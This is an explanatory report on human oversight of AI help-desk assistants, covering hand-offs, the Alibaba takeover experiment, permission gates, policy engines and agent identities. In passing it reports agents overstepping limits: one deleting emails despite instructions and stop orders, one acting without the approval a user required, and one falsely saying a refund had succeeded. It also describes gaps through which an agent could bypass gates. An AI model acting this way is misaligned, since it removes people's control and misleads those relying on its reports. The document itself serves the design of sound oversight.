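Atlassian's assistant, Request Resolver, handles ticket ownership differently in its two modes. In supervised mode, an analyst reviews the plan and starts it, and the ticket then lists both the analyst and the assistant as assignees. If the assistant has to stop, it leaves an internal note and tags the last team member assigned, according to Atlassian's *Get started with Request Resolver*.

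In autonomous mode, the assistant assigns the ticket to itself, starts immediately, and waits for a team member if it gets stuck. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* tells administrators to add a custom field if they want to track paused tickets. Without this field, a paused ticket could easily look like one in progress, since it has an assignee and some completed steps.

A stricter arrangement is for the current owner to keep the case until a new one accepts it. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose this in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for work that people and AI agents share. The current owner sends the proposed receiver a summary, the status, the next action, any obstacles and the rules that apply. This prevents the assistant from giving up a case before someone else has taken it, but the case still has to wait if no analyst is working,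 as may happen at night.

Some systems can look for someone who is free. Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* describes a connector that uses the context of a conversation to route it to a skilled person, depending on availability. When nobody is available, the company needs a rule for what the assistant does next. The assistant could page the on-call engineer about a suspected break-in or a widespread outage. In most other cases, it would open a ticket, give the requester a realistic time for a reply, and leave her machine as usable as possible.

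The draft from Shahid and colleagues also lets an agent ask a person a short question with a time limit and a default answer. If the assistant asks whether to keep trying the new VPN client and nobody replies, a sensible default is to restore the old one. For a blocked account, the default should be to keep it blocked.

A long queue at midday causes much the same problem as an unstaffed office at night. After an hour, the requester may have rebooted, switched to her phone's connection or asked a colleague for help, so the record may no longer match the state of her laptop. The analyst can see from the times in the table how old each fact is, and he should repeat the important checks before acting.

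### Half-finished changes

If a conversation breaks off halfway, the analyst can ignore the assistant's answers and start again, which annoys the requester and takes a few minutes. An unfinished automated change can be harder to recover from because it can leave the system in a condition that no runbook covers. For example, if the assistant removes the old VPN client but stops before installing the new one, the requester's laptop is worse off than before she asked for help. If the company's remote support tool also runs over the VPN, the analyst can't reach the laptop remotely.

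Starting again may also do harm. If the assistant cancelled an employee's second login factor and stopped before she registered a new one, a second reset may invalidate the registration link she is about to use. Some commands also run late. A restart the assistant sent to the device management system may wait until the laptop next connects, then interrupt the analyst's repair an hour later. The assistant should therefore list or cancel any pending commands, and lose the ability to act on the case once the analyst accepts it.

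Pausing a plan as a safeguard can leave a change half-finished. Request Resolver carries out a plan step by step and pauses at steps in which it has low confidence, which Atlassian says are usually irreversible ones such as deleting files, closing tickets or sending external emails. It also pauses when a step needs a tool that nobody has set up. For example, if a plan removes an employee from her old access group in step three and adds her to the new one in step five, but step four needs a person, she may have neither kind of access until someone handles it. Checking the whole plan for steps that would cause a pause before carrying out any of it would prevent some of these half-finished changes.

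The other remedy is to undo the changes, if the assistant still can. In Shahid and colleagues' protocol, a rollback adds a correction to the case record without erasing earlier entries, so the analyst can still see what went wrong. But this rollback changes only the record. Putting the software back on the laptop takes a separate procedure, and someone has to check that it worked.

### The Alibaba experiment

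*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how well people recover cases that an AI has started, although in online retail, not IT support. It covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI system from 15 August to the end of the month, while the other 345 went on handling every chat themselves.

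The AI could be used only for standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied written procedures like those the workers used. Each of these chats had a designated worker who could watch it, take it over at any time and stayed responsible for finishing it. These workers also handled their ordinary chats from start to finish.

Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the AI arrived. The table shows the effect of having the AI. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats.

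| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Eligible for the AI | −15.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.41 |
| Never handled by the AI | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.09 |

The AI made its own chats faster, but customers liked them less. It also seems more likely than not that the AI left slightly more problems unsolved, though this is less certain. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited, but the margin of error around their estimated rise of 2.3 points runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

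Only 17% of customers left a rating. That share was about the same in both groups, so a difference in who responded probably doesn't explain the fall in ratings.

### Three kinds of takeover

People took over about 65% of the AI's chats. Wang and colleagues classified these takeovers by their trigger. In a technical escalation, a monitoring program detected that the customer's request was beyond the AI's abilities. In an emotional escalation, another program detected frustration or doubt. In a human-initiated escalation, the supervising worker stepped in before either program flagged the chat.

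To judge the results, the researchers paired each of 11,069 AI chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone, matching them on issue type, the customer's history, the worker's earlier performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
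| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |

These percentages for duration differ from the paper's because the paper treats differences in logarithms as percentages. This hardly matters for small effects, but in the last row it gives a saving of 64.6% instead of 48%.

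In technical escalations, customers waited longer, but they rated the chat as highly as one with a person throughout and came back no more often. In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 and received only 598 back. The AI replied that the refund had gone through without any problem. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and refunded the fee.

Emotional escalations did worst on every measure but were also the rarest. When each row's fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, roughly two-thirds of the total comes from chats in which nobody intervened, and better hand-offs would not help those customers. These customers didn't come back more often than others, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the AI's manner rather than its solutions.

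### Why the late takeovers went badly

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the emotional cases is that workers try less hard when they see little chance of saving a chat. By the time the monitor raises the alarm, the customer has been through several useless exchanges and is already angry. The researchers connect the reduced effort to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after concluding that one's actions make no difference.

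They measured effort only after the takeover, using message logs and a language model that scored what the workers wrote. Human raters checked a sample of the scores and mostly agreed with them.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before replying | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
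| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Quality of solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 57% | 44% | 57% |

The figures only partly support the explanation. The biggest gap is in the worker's share of the chat, and it mostly reflects how late the worker took over. Judging from the averages, the AI had gone through roughly seven exchanges before an emotional takeover and about three before a technical one, so the worker's share would have been smaller even with equal effort. Workers sent about a tenth fewer messages after emotional takeovers. The difference in initiative is stronger evidence for the explanation.

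There are also explanations that don't fault the workers. After seven exchanges the worker may have fewer questions left to ask, and an angry customer may stop answering. Empathy scores were about the same in all three groups, which suggests the workers weren't simply indifferent. Nobody asked the workers whether they thought the chats were lost, so that step of the argument is a plausible guess.

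The case for stepping in earlier rests on comparing the emotional takeovers with the human-initiated ones. Workers who stepped in on their own did so sooner, while customers were only moderately upset. Repeat contacts fell by about 3 points after these takeovers but rose by 6 after the emotional ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. The ratings are less clear, because the gap between a fall of 0.52 and one of 0.93 could be due to chance, going by the published margins of error.

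Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not the kinds of escalation. A customer who learns halfway through a chat that the rules don't allow a refund might get angry whether she is talking to an AI or a person. In the AI group, her chat becomes an emotional escalation, but it is matched with any chat in the other group that had a similar opening, and many of those will have ended calmly. Some of the damage in the emotional row may therefore come from the bad news rather than the late takeover. Workers may also have chosen to rescue chats they could see were easy to save.

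The same reasoning makes two other results more convincing. Workers brought technical escalations up to the normal standard, even though these were the requests that had proved too hard for the AI. Customers also gave lower ratings to chats without any escalation, which were presumably among the smoothest.

Alibaba could have tested timing directly by setting the frustration monitor to go off at the first sign of annoyance in some randomly chosen chats and later in others. Until someone runs such a test, intervening earlier is a reasonable but unproven choice. Some evidence supports it, but it leads to more unnecessary hand-offs.

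The study has two more limits as a guide to IT support. The AI dates from May 2024, and a current one would probably misread fewer customers and finish more of the chats, so the 65% takeover rate is a poor estimate for today's products. The study also didn't separate out chats in which the AI had left a change unfinished, so the good result for technical escalations doesn't show that an analyst can easily repair a half-installed VPN client.

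The argument for early takeover may be stronger on a help desk than on Taobao, because each further attempt by the assistant can change the machine again. The analyst then has more to check and possibly more to undo.

### Who should watch the assistant

A company can give supervision to specialists or spread it among people who also handle their own cases. Wang and colleagues think specialists would notice trouble sooner and be more willing to step in. But they also expect that specialists would lose touch with ordinary problems, let their skills fade, and spend their days with people an AI has already annoyed.

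Alibaba chose the mixed arrangement, and the chats that the AI never touched improved slightly. Their ratings rose by 0.09, and they finished a little faster. Workers switched from these chats to others less often and spent about six seconds less away from each, out of an average of about three and a half minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI took over enough routine work to free some of the workers' attention for the harder chats.

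The gain is only 0.09 per chat, but it applies to 94% of chats, so it outweighs the 0.41 loss on the AI's own chats, which make up the remaining 6%. The average rating for all chats could therefore rise slightly even though the AI's customers were clearly less happy. A company would have to look at both the overall average and the AI's own chats to see both effects.

Pay may explain part of the shift in attention. Alibaba paid workers a fixed amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus for chats that the AI never handled. Wang and colleagues describe pay for AI-eligible chats as based on volume alone. Workers handled about three chats at once, so they had a good reason to focus on the ones with a bonus and leave the others to the AI. Salaried analysts wouldn't have that incentive, so a help desk might see less improvement in its other tickets, and perhaps better supervision of the AI.

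One weakness of the mixed arrangement is that workers started only about 19% of the takeovers themselves, while the monitoring programs triggered the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better frustration monitor could make up for some of this. But a help-desk worker repairing one laptop will probably not notice that the assistant is making a mistake on another.

No one in the experiment worked as a full-time supervisor, so the proposed advantages of specialists are untested. A small help desk may not be able to have one anyway, since a team of five can hardly spare someone just to watch the assistant. It could rotate analysts through supervision shifts, which might keep their skills fresh while giving the assistant somebody's full attention, but the experiment didn't try this either. Slower effects, such as fading skills and exhaustion, would take months to appear, and the experiment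 ran for only 17 days. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the next morning, which left no comparison group.

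## Which actions need permission, and how is the rule enforced?

A permission gate doesn't require anyone to monitor the assistant, but it delays work. A company therefore has to choose which actions need one and make sure the assistant can't bypass it.

### Sorting the actions

Whether an action needs permission depends mostly on four properties: whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, how sensitive the data is, and which access rights it uses or grants. AWS's design advice page *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers using only impact and reversibility. An agent performs "autonomous" actions by itself. It also performs "notify" actions, but an operator is told about them. "Approve" actions wait until a person approves them.

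A company judging whether an action is reversible can easily overlook the consequences. It has to ask whether it could undo those as well as the setting. For example, an administrator can remove an employee from a privileged group in seconds, but nobody can take back data that she, or someone using her login, copied while she was a member.

Actions that only read data can also do harm. GitLab, a software development platform, sorts its agents' tools into those that read, write and delete. By default, the reading tools run freely and the others require permission, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan labels data sensitivity separately from the type of action, because opening a bank record changes nothing but still reveals someone's finances. On a help desk, connection logs are mildly sensitive,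 while the contents of a mailbox can be extremely sensitive.

What an assistant can do depends partly on whose rights it uses. ServiceNow's agents normally run with the roles of the person who invoked them, but an administrator can give an agent its own identity with higher, fixed roles. An employee with few rights can then trigger an action she couldn't perform herself. Access lists control who may start the agent, but ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* warns that they don't limit what it does afterwards. Permission gates therefore matter more for such an agent.

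The five actions from the VPN example sort as follows.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who and what it affects | Rights involved | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the connection logs | There is nothing to undo | Her, and records of when and where she worked | Reading only | Allow and record |
| (b) Restart a network service on her laptop | The connection returns by itself | Her, for a few seconds | Ordinary control of one laptop | Allow, but tell her first |
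| (c) Reinstall the VPN client and reboot | The software yes, unsaved work no | Her and her open files | Installing software on one laptop | Ask her |
| (d) Reset her second login factor | The setting yes, an impostor's actions no | Her, and everything her account can open | Changing how she proves who she is | Require approval and an identity check outside the chat |
| (e) Add her to a privileged access group | The membership yes, its use no | Everyone who relies on those systems | Granting new rights | Require authorisation from the system owner |

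One bad property should be enough to move an action to a stricter tier. If the company averaged the four properties, action (e) might pass because it is quick, common and, in theory, easy to reverse. Yan's software applies the strictest rule that matches, which seems right for a help desk too. Actions (c), (d) and (e) would still all fall in AWS's "approve" tier, although different people have to approve them.

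### Standard changes

IT departments had to decide which changes need permission long before AI. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, distinguishes standard changes from normal ones. A standard change carries little risk and follows a documented procedure, so the department authorises the procedure once and staff use it without asking again. Someone assesses and authorises each normal change individually. Installing approved software on a laptop is usually a standard change, while moving the company's email to a new system is usually a normal one.

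A standing rule for an assistant is a similar decision, made in advance, to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. But a standard change authorises a known procedure, while a standing rule may authorise anything a tool can do. For example, a rule that allows "restart a service" covers both the network service on one laptop and the VPN server that everyone shares. The difference is small if administrators have built the workflow beforehand. If the model writes its own commands, the rule needs conditions on the device, the service and the requester to be as narrow as a standard change.

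Microsoft's *Run Modes* suggests a way to decide which actions a standing rule should allow. It covers Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, spend two to four weeks watching what the agent recommends, and then switch the patterns they always approve to autonomous mode.

This is sensible, but a few weeks may not provide many cases. If a pattern came up 12 times and every proposal was right, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Reviewers may also have approved everything because they had stopped reading. It would be safer to count how often the action fixed the fault without breaking anything else, and to put the action back under review if a run causes harm. Some actions, such as adding users to a privileged group, should always be reviewed, because a hundred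 correct additions don't show that the next requester is entitled to join.

### What each product leaves ungated

Vendors differ on which actions need permission, according to their own documentation. Of the products below, ServiceNow's and Atlassian's handle ordinary help-desk requests, while Azure SRE Agent manages cloud systems and GitLab's agents help write software. The AWS row describes advice to developers, not a product's default behaviour.

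| Product or advice | What waits for a person | What runs without one | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow's AI agents | Each tool that an administrator sets to supervised | Tools set to autonomous | The workflow stays paused |
| Request Resolver (Atlassian) | In supervised mode, the start of the plan; in both modes, low-confidence steps | In autonomous mode, the start and all other steps | The plan stays paused |
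| Azure SRE Agent in review mode | Commands that change Azure infrastructure | Emails, Teams posts and queries to outside data sources | The command stays paused |
| GitLab's agents | By default, tools that write or delete | By default, tools that read | The agent stays paused |
| AWS's tiers | High-risk or irreversible actions | Low-risk actions, and medium-risk ones with a notice | A second reviewer decides, or a safe default applies |

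Azure requires approval based on the type of system involved, not the harm an action could do. An app restart that takes a minute needs approval, but sending an email doesn't, even though it can't be undone and may carry log data out of the company. Customers can fix this by adding rules for individual tools. They also have to check the mode of each automation, because a new agent starts in review mode while its incident response plans default to autonomous mode.

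Atlassian recommends autonomous mode for requests that rarely involve sensitive data and usually lead to the same plan. Its examples include access to apps and groups. But a predictable action can still do harm, and adding someone to a privileged group may take the same three steps every time. The advice works for adding someone to a mailing list, or when the right person has approved the request before the assistant sees it, but following it for action (e) would be a mistake.

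ServiceNow leaves most decisions about which actions need permission to its customers. *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions, and an administrator decides which tools those are. However, a single system setting, off by default, can make workflows run fully autonomously and override supervised mode for the tools in them. An auditor who checked every tool but missed that setting could wrongly conclude that those actions required permission.

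Approval policies in Creatio's business software default to "Observe", which logs the agent's calls but lets them run. Only "Enforce" holds a call until someone approves it. Starting with "Observe" is a good way to find out how many approval requests a new rule would generate, but the rule won't hold any calls until someone changes the setting.

Access rights are harder to switch off by accident. According to Microsoft, if Azure's agent lacks the rights for a command, it has to ask a user for temporary access, even in autonomous mode. So a company that wants a person involved in every change to a privileged group could deny the assistant the right to make those changes.

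### When nobody answers

*Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents*, a developer's blog post, describes an agent that was supposed to open a ServiceNow ticket whenever an email arrived and reply with the ticket number. It stopped at the message "Waiting for user" without creating a ticket or sending a reply. An unattended assistant can easily stall this way because it asks a question in a conversation that nobody has open.

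ServiceNow's supervised workflows pause until the chosen support user responds, according to its *Use an AI agent action*. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* says that colleagues can see the question, but only the person in the "Supervised by" field can answer it. This makes responsibility clear, but the ticket stalls if that person has gone home. The chat panel also times out after two idle hours by default, though administrators can change this, according to ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025).

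AWS lists approval workflows without time limits among common design mistakes. The right limit depends on the work. A code example from Cloudflare gives a manager seven days to approve an expense claim, which would be far too long for an employee who can't reach the VPN. A help desk might give the requester a few minutes to answer a question and a system owner an hour, then pass unanswered questions to a deputy.

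After the last limit, silence should normally count as a refusal. For reversible actions, Yan instead proposes a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would suit action (b), since restarting the network service does little harm if the employee misses the message. It would suit the reboot in (c) poorly, because an employee who doesn't answer may have left a document unsaved.

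An approval can go out of date, just as a hand-off record can. If the assistant makes a plan at nine o'clock and an owner approves it at five, the assistant should diagnose the problem again before acting. If its plan changes, it needs a new approval.

### How a policy engine checks a command

A written rule must be applied every time to be useful. A policy engine does this with ordinary, non-AI software that checks each proposed action against written rules before it runs. AWS made a policy engine for AI agents generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It works at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code.

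The rules are in Cedar, a language for access policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the order of decisions, which would work like this for the restart in the VPN case:

1. The assistant proposes a call to the restart tool, naming the laptop and the service. The requester's identity comes from her sign-in, not from what she typed in the chat.
2. The gateway holds the call and passes these details to the policy engine.
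3. The engine looks for any "forbid" rule that matches. A rule against restarting shared servers doesn't apply to her laptop, so the check continues. If it did apply, the engine would refuse the call, whatever the other rules allowed.
4. The engine looks for a "permit" rule that matches, such as one that allows a restart on a laptop registered to the requester. It finds one and allows the call.
5. If no rule of either kind had matched, the engine would have refused the call.
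6. The gateway runs the tool or returns the refusal, and the system logs the decision.

The engine always gives the same answer for the same facts. If an employee writes that she is the head of IT and needs the VPN server restarted, the model may request the restart, but her message doesn't change the facts that the engine checks. But the engine checks only calls that pass through the gateway. If the assistant also has a password for the VPN server, it can bypass the check.

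Cedar returns only allow or deny, so a company has to build the "ask" step separately. For action (e), the rules could deny any addition to a privileged group unless the call includes a recorded approval, which another system collects from the owner. The assistant must not be able to write that record itself.

Azure SRE Agent applies its rules in a different order. The rules match tool names and command text, and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes how they combine. A matching deny rule blocks the command. Otherwise, a matching allow rule lets it run at once, even in review mode. If only an ask rule matches, the agent waits for approval in review mode but approves the command automatically in autonomous mode. If no rule matches, the tool's default applies, which may be to run the command.

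Any user can override an administrator's ask rule in her own conversation by adding an allow rule, because allow takes priority over ask. Even without an allow rule, an ask rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask for permission unless the agent is in review mode. An administrator needs a deny rule to be certain that a command never runs.

The systems also differ in what they do when no one has written a rule. AWS's engine refuses the action, Yan's software asks the user, and GitLab's lets a tool run if neither a rule nor a default covers it. If GitLab's rule service fails, though, the agent gets no tools. Refusing by default causes more trouble at first because every forgotten permit rule blocks somebody's work, but the company soon hears about those mistakes. It might not hear about a missing deny rule until someone deletes the wrong thing.

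Policy engines apply rules as written, including any errors. One of AWS's own examples is supposed to allow refunds of 500 dollars or less, but the rule only allows amounts below 500. That error is harmless, but a gap in a ban could be worse. In Azure, the pattern `bash(az * delete *)` blocks delete commands in all the command-line tools but doesn't cover Python scripts, which need their own rule. GitLab notes that an agent may try another approach after a person rejects an action, so a company should expect an agent to come across such gaps even without bad intent.

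A policy engine also can't check whether an action makes sense. It would let the assistant restart the same laptop's network service repeatedly unless someone had written a limit.

### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest way to require permission is to tell the model to ask first. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, gave that instruction to an AI agent called OpenClaw, but it began deleting her emails anyway.

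Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a long session to fit its model's text limit. Compaction removed the instruction. Screenshots show her asking at 6:00 what the agent was doing and ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She had to run to the computer it was working on.

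This is one person's account of one agent on a private mailbox, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But the same problem could easily occur on a help desk, where a ticket may contain thousands of lines of logs. A test on short tickets wouldn't reveal it, just as the small inbox didn't.

Besides being lost, a company's instruction in a prompt may have to compete with hostile text in an email or a ticket. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, because language models don't reliably separate commands from data. A policy engine keeps its rules outside the conversation, where neither compaction nor hostile text can change them. If the delete tool had required a recorded approval, Yue's emails wouldn't have been deleted, even after the agent lost her instruction.

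Her orders to stop were also just messages to the model, so they had the same weakness as the original instruction. A stop control should cut off the assistant's access to its tools. In Request Resolver, a team member can select "Stop" on the ticket at any time, and ServiceNow offers a similar "Cancel" command for a running workflow.

Telling the model to ask for permission is still useful, but preventing damage shouldn't depend on that instruction. An assistant given the rules will propose fewer actions that the engine has to refuse, and it can explain to the requester why it needs her approval.

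### A second model as reviewer

A second AI model can check whether an action fits the user's request, which fixed rules do badly. Yan tested this with a simulated day in which an assistant handled email, travel and other personal tasks. The reviewing model was given the user's task, the current request and a neutral description of each action, and it either allowed the action or sent it to the user. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The reviewer sent all seven to the user, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required.

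That is a good result that a rule could hardly have matched. A policy that allows purchases under 50 dollars would have let the assistant buy an airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. But 18 prepared actions are a small test, and none contained text meant to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer is also a language model, so a message that fools the assistant may fool it too. Sending an action to the user doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped, because the user may approve it.

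AI can also label the tools beforehand, so that fixed rules can act on the labels. Yan had a model read the descriptions of 120 tools and label what each could do, such as delete, send or spend. When Yan then simulated a ban on each category, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across runs. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

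A help desk can mostly avoid this problem by having people label the tools. ServiceNow limits an agent to 20 tools by default, and an administrator and a security specialist could label that many in an afternoon. Tools that run arbitrary commands are the exception, since their effect depends on the command.

If a company uses both a policy engine and a reviewing model, the model should only be able to make the outcome stricter. It could require the requester's confirmation for an action the rules allow, but it couldn't allow one they forbid. Azure SRE Agent doesn't enforce this limit. Its highest level of control is a "hook", a check that may be a script or a language model. If a customer's hook allows an action, it overrides even a global deny rule. Only administrators can create hooks, and Azure logs every override, but an administrator could easily weaken existing bans by adding an AI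 reviewer intended as an extra safeguard.

### Constant questions or hidden review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They split a permission system into three parts: someone specifies a policy, the system derives an internal rule from it, and something enforces the rule when the agent acts.

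AWS's product shows why the split is useful. An administrator can write a policy in plain English, such as "analysts may reset passwords, except for administrators' accounts". A language model translates this into Cedar, automated checks test for conditions that are too broad or impossible to meet, and the policy engine enforces the result. The engine applies the rule consistently even if the translation is wrong. The example could mean that nobody may reset an administrator's password, or only that analysts may not. Someone has to read the derived rule, or at least test it on cases with known answers.

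Michael and Roesner assessed 21 systems on whether they took little effort to use, expressed policies formally and precisely, and enforced them predictably. Twelve took little effort, 11 used formal policies and 12 had predictable enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. This matters in a company because employees change jobs, and a rule that was right when it was set may be wrong a few months later.

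The commercial agents usually offered a choice between frequent approval requests and automatic review by AI. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser remotely, the researchers couldn't set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on or off only for all tools at once.

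Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes decided that approval wasn't necessary. In one test, it created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless and the inference was probably right, but the user had chosen to be asked and couldn't turn off the automatic review without blocking the tool.

These were general-purpose agents in May and June 2026, and their settings may well have changed since. Companies are also better placed than the individual users Michael and Roesner had in mind, because a help desk's administrators can write fixed rules once for everybody, so that the assistant asks requesters only about actions that need their consent. The danger of hidden review remains, so a company buying an assistant should ask whether "requires approval" always means approval by a person, and then test this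 with a few harmless actions.

### How many gates?

One reason to require permission for fewer actions is speed. Amazon's VIGIL took about 37 seconds to fix the crashing application described earlier. With a ten-minute wait for an analyst, the repair would have taken 17 times as long. When an action is easy to reverse, it often makes more sense to act, check the result and undo any mistake than to wait for permission.

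The cost rule for hand-offs can be adapted to show when a gate pays for itself. As before, let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is right and $c_w$ the cost of a wrong one. Let $r$ be the share of wrong actions that the person at the gate would catch, and $c_g$ the cost of asking, including the wait. If that person never refuses a right action, the gate is worth having when

$$(1-p)\,r\,c_w > c_g.$$

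If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a person catches 80% of its errors, asking permission prevents a mistake in 4% of actions. If restarting the network service by mistake wastes two minutes, asking saves about five seconds per restart on average, which is less than it takes to read and answer the question. If a badly timed reboot wastes an hour, asking saves 2.4 minutes per reboot, which justifies a 15-second question to the requester but not a five-minute review by an analyst. These numbers are illustrative, and the share of errors caught, $r$, is the hardest to know. It probably falls as people get more permission requests, in which case unnecessary requests also make people less likely to catch errors when permission is needed.

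The best argument for more gates is that software repeats its mistakes. The formula treats each action separately, but a single bad help article can lead an assistant to make the same wrong change repeatedly. If it puts a wrong VPN setting on 60 laptops an hour and nobody notices for four hours, analysts have 240 laptops to repair. At 40 minutes each, that is 160 hours of work, even though each change was minor and reversible. An analyst making the same mistake by hand would have reached far fewer laptops in that time.

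The usual automatic limits may not catch this. By default, ServiceNow aborts further runs after 50 matching ones have created records within 15 minutes, but the faulty VPN fix would run only 15 times in that time. ServiceNow also has a "kill switch", which by default only warns. It counts a record as a problem after repeated activity on it, and treats the agent as out of control once there are 25 such records. An assistant that changed each of the 240 laptops once would presumably never trigger it. Both limits are meant for agents stuck in a loop, so they can miss an agent that makes the same wrong change once on each machine.

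Requiring approval at set points in the batch would work better than asking 240 separate questions. An analyst could approve the first few uses of a new fix, and the assistant could then continue without asking until it had changed a set number of machines. If it had been required to stop after 60 laptops until someone checked that the VPN worked on a few of them, repairing the mistake would have taken 40 hours instead of 160.

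## Whose permission is needed?

A permission gate protects the company only if the right person answers it, and in the VPN case the right person depends on the action. The employee can consent to a reboot of her laptop, but only the group's owner can authorise her access to a privileged group. She is also entitled to approve a reset of her second login factor, but the assistant can't yet be sure it is talking to her.

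Some actions need permission from two people. If the fix is to install a test version of the VPN client, the client's owner must authorise it and the employee must agree to the reboot. The assistant should ask the owner first, because the owner's answer can hold for a day, while the employee's answer about timing may be out of date in ten minutes.

### When the requester approves her own request

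Separation of duties is the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it (*SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). *Separation of duties*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, adds that someone else should monitor the action, so that nobody can both do something forbidden and hide it.

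A chat assistant can let employees approve their own access requests without breaking any rule in the software. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* describes a ready-made agent that shows the user a record and updates it if the user approves. That is fine when the user is adding a note to her own ticket. But suppose a company uses the same pattern for group membership and gives the agent the right to change groups. An employee asks for access, the assistant proposes the change, and she clicks yes. The log then contains a request, an approval and an action, although the employee made every decision herself.

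The assistant doesn't count as the second party when it carries out a change the user approved, because it has no reason of its own to refuse her and her messages steer what it does. The separation is real only if something she can't influence can block the action, such as a rule that the group's owner wrote into the policy engine. In that case the owner has given authorisation in advance.

NIST distinguishes two ways to enforce the principle. A company can define conflicting roles that nobody may hold together, or it can check for a conflict at the time of access. The second suits a help desk better because system owners use the help desk too. An owner can request access herself and approve other people's requests, but she can't approve her own. For action (e), the policy engine would have to confirm that the approver is on the group's list of owners and is neither the person in the chat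 nor the person who will receive the access. These can be different people, such as when an analyst files a request for a colleague.

### The identity an assistant acts under

If a gate's request goes to the wrong person, the assistant's own rights may be the only remaining safeguard. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* calls an agent that runs with its invoker's roles a "dynamic user", and one with its own account an "AI user". As a third option, an administrator can restrict a dynamic user's roles to an approved list, which ServiceNow calls role filtering or role masking.

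Suppose an agent has a tool that changes group membership, and nobody has put a permission gate in front of it.

| Identity | Roles the agent can use | An ordinary employee asks to join the group | An account administrator asks for the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's own | All of hers | The change fails | It works, and the agent could also use every other role the administrator has |
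| A reduced set | Those she has that are also on the approved list | The change fails | It works if the list includes group changes, and her other roles stay out of reach |
| A separate AI account | All of that account's | It works if the account can change groups | The same |

ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* gives the rule for the reduced set as an intersection:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{invoker}} \cap R_{\text{approved}}$$

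Masking can therefore remove roles but never add any, so an employee can't use such an agent to do something she couldn't do by hand. This is a strong guarantee but also a serious limitation, because ordinary employees have few rights and often contact the help desk for exactly that reason. A company that wants the assistant to do more for them has to give it its own account and then require permission from someone other than the requester.

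The guarantee also has a gap, because the invoker in the formula may not be a person. ServiceNow's agents can sit in a chain in which a workflow starts an agent and the agent runs tools. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, the software checks each step against the roles passed down from the step before. If the workflow runs under an AI account, the agent below it gets

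$$R_{\text{agent}} = R_{\text{AI account}} \cap R_{\text{approved}},$$

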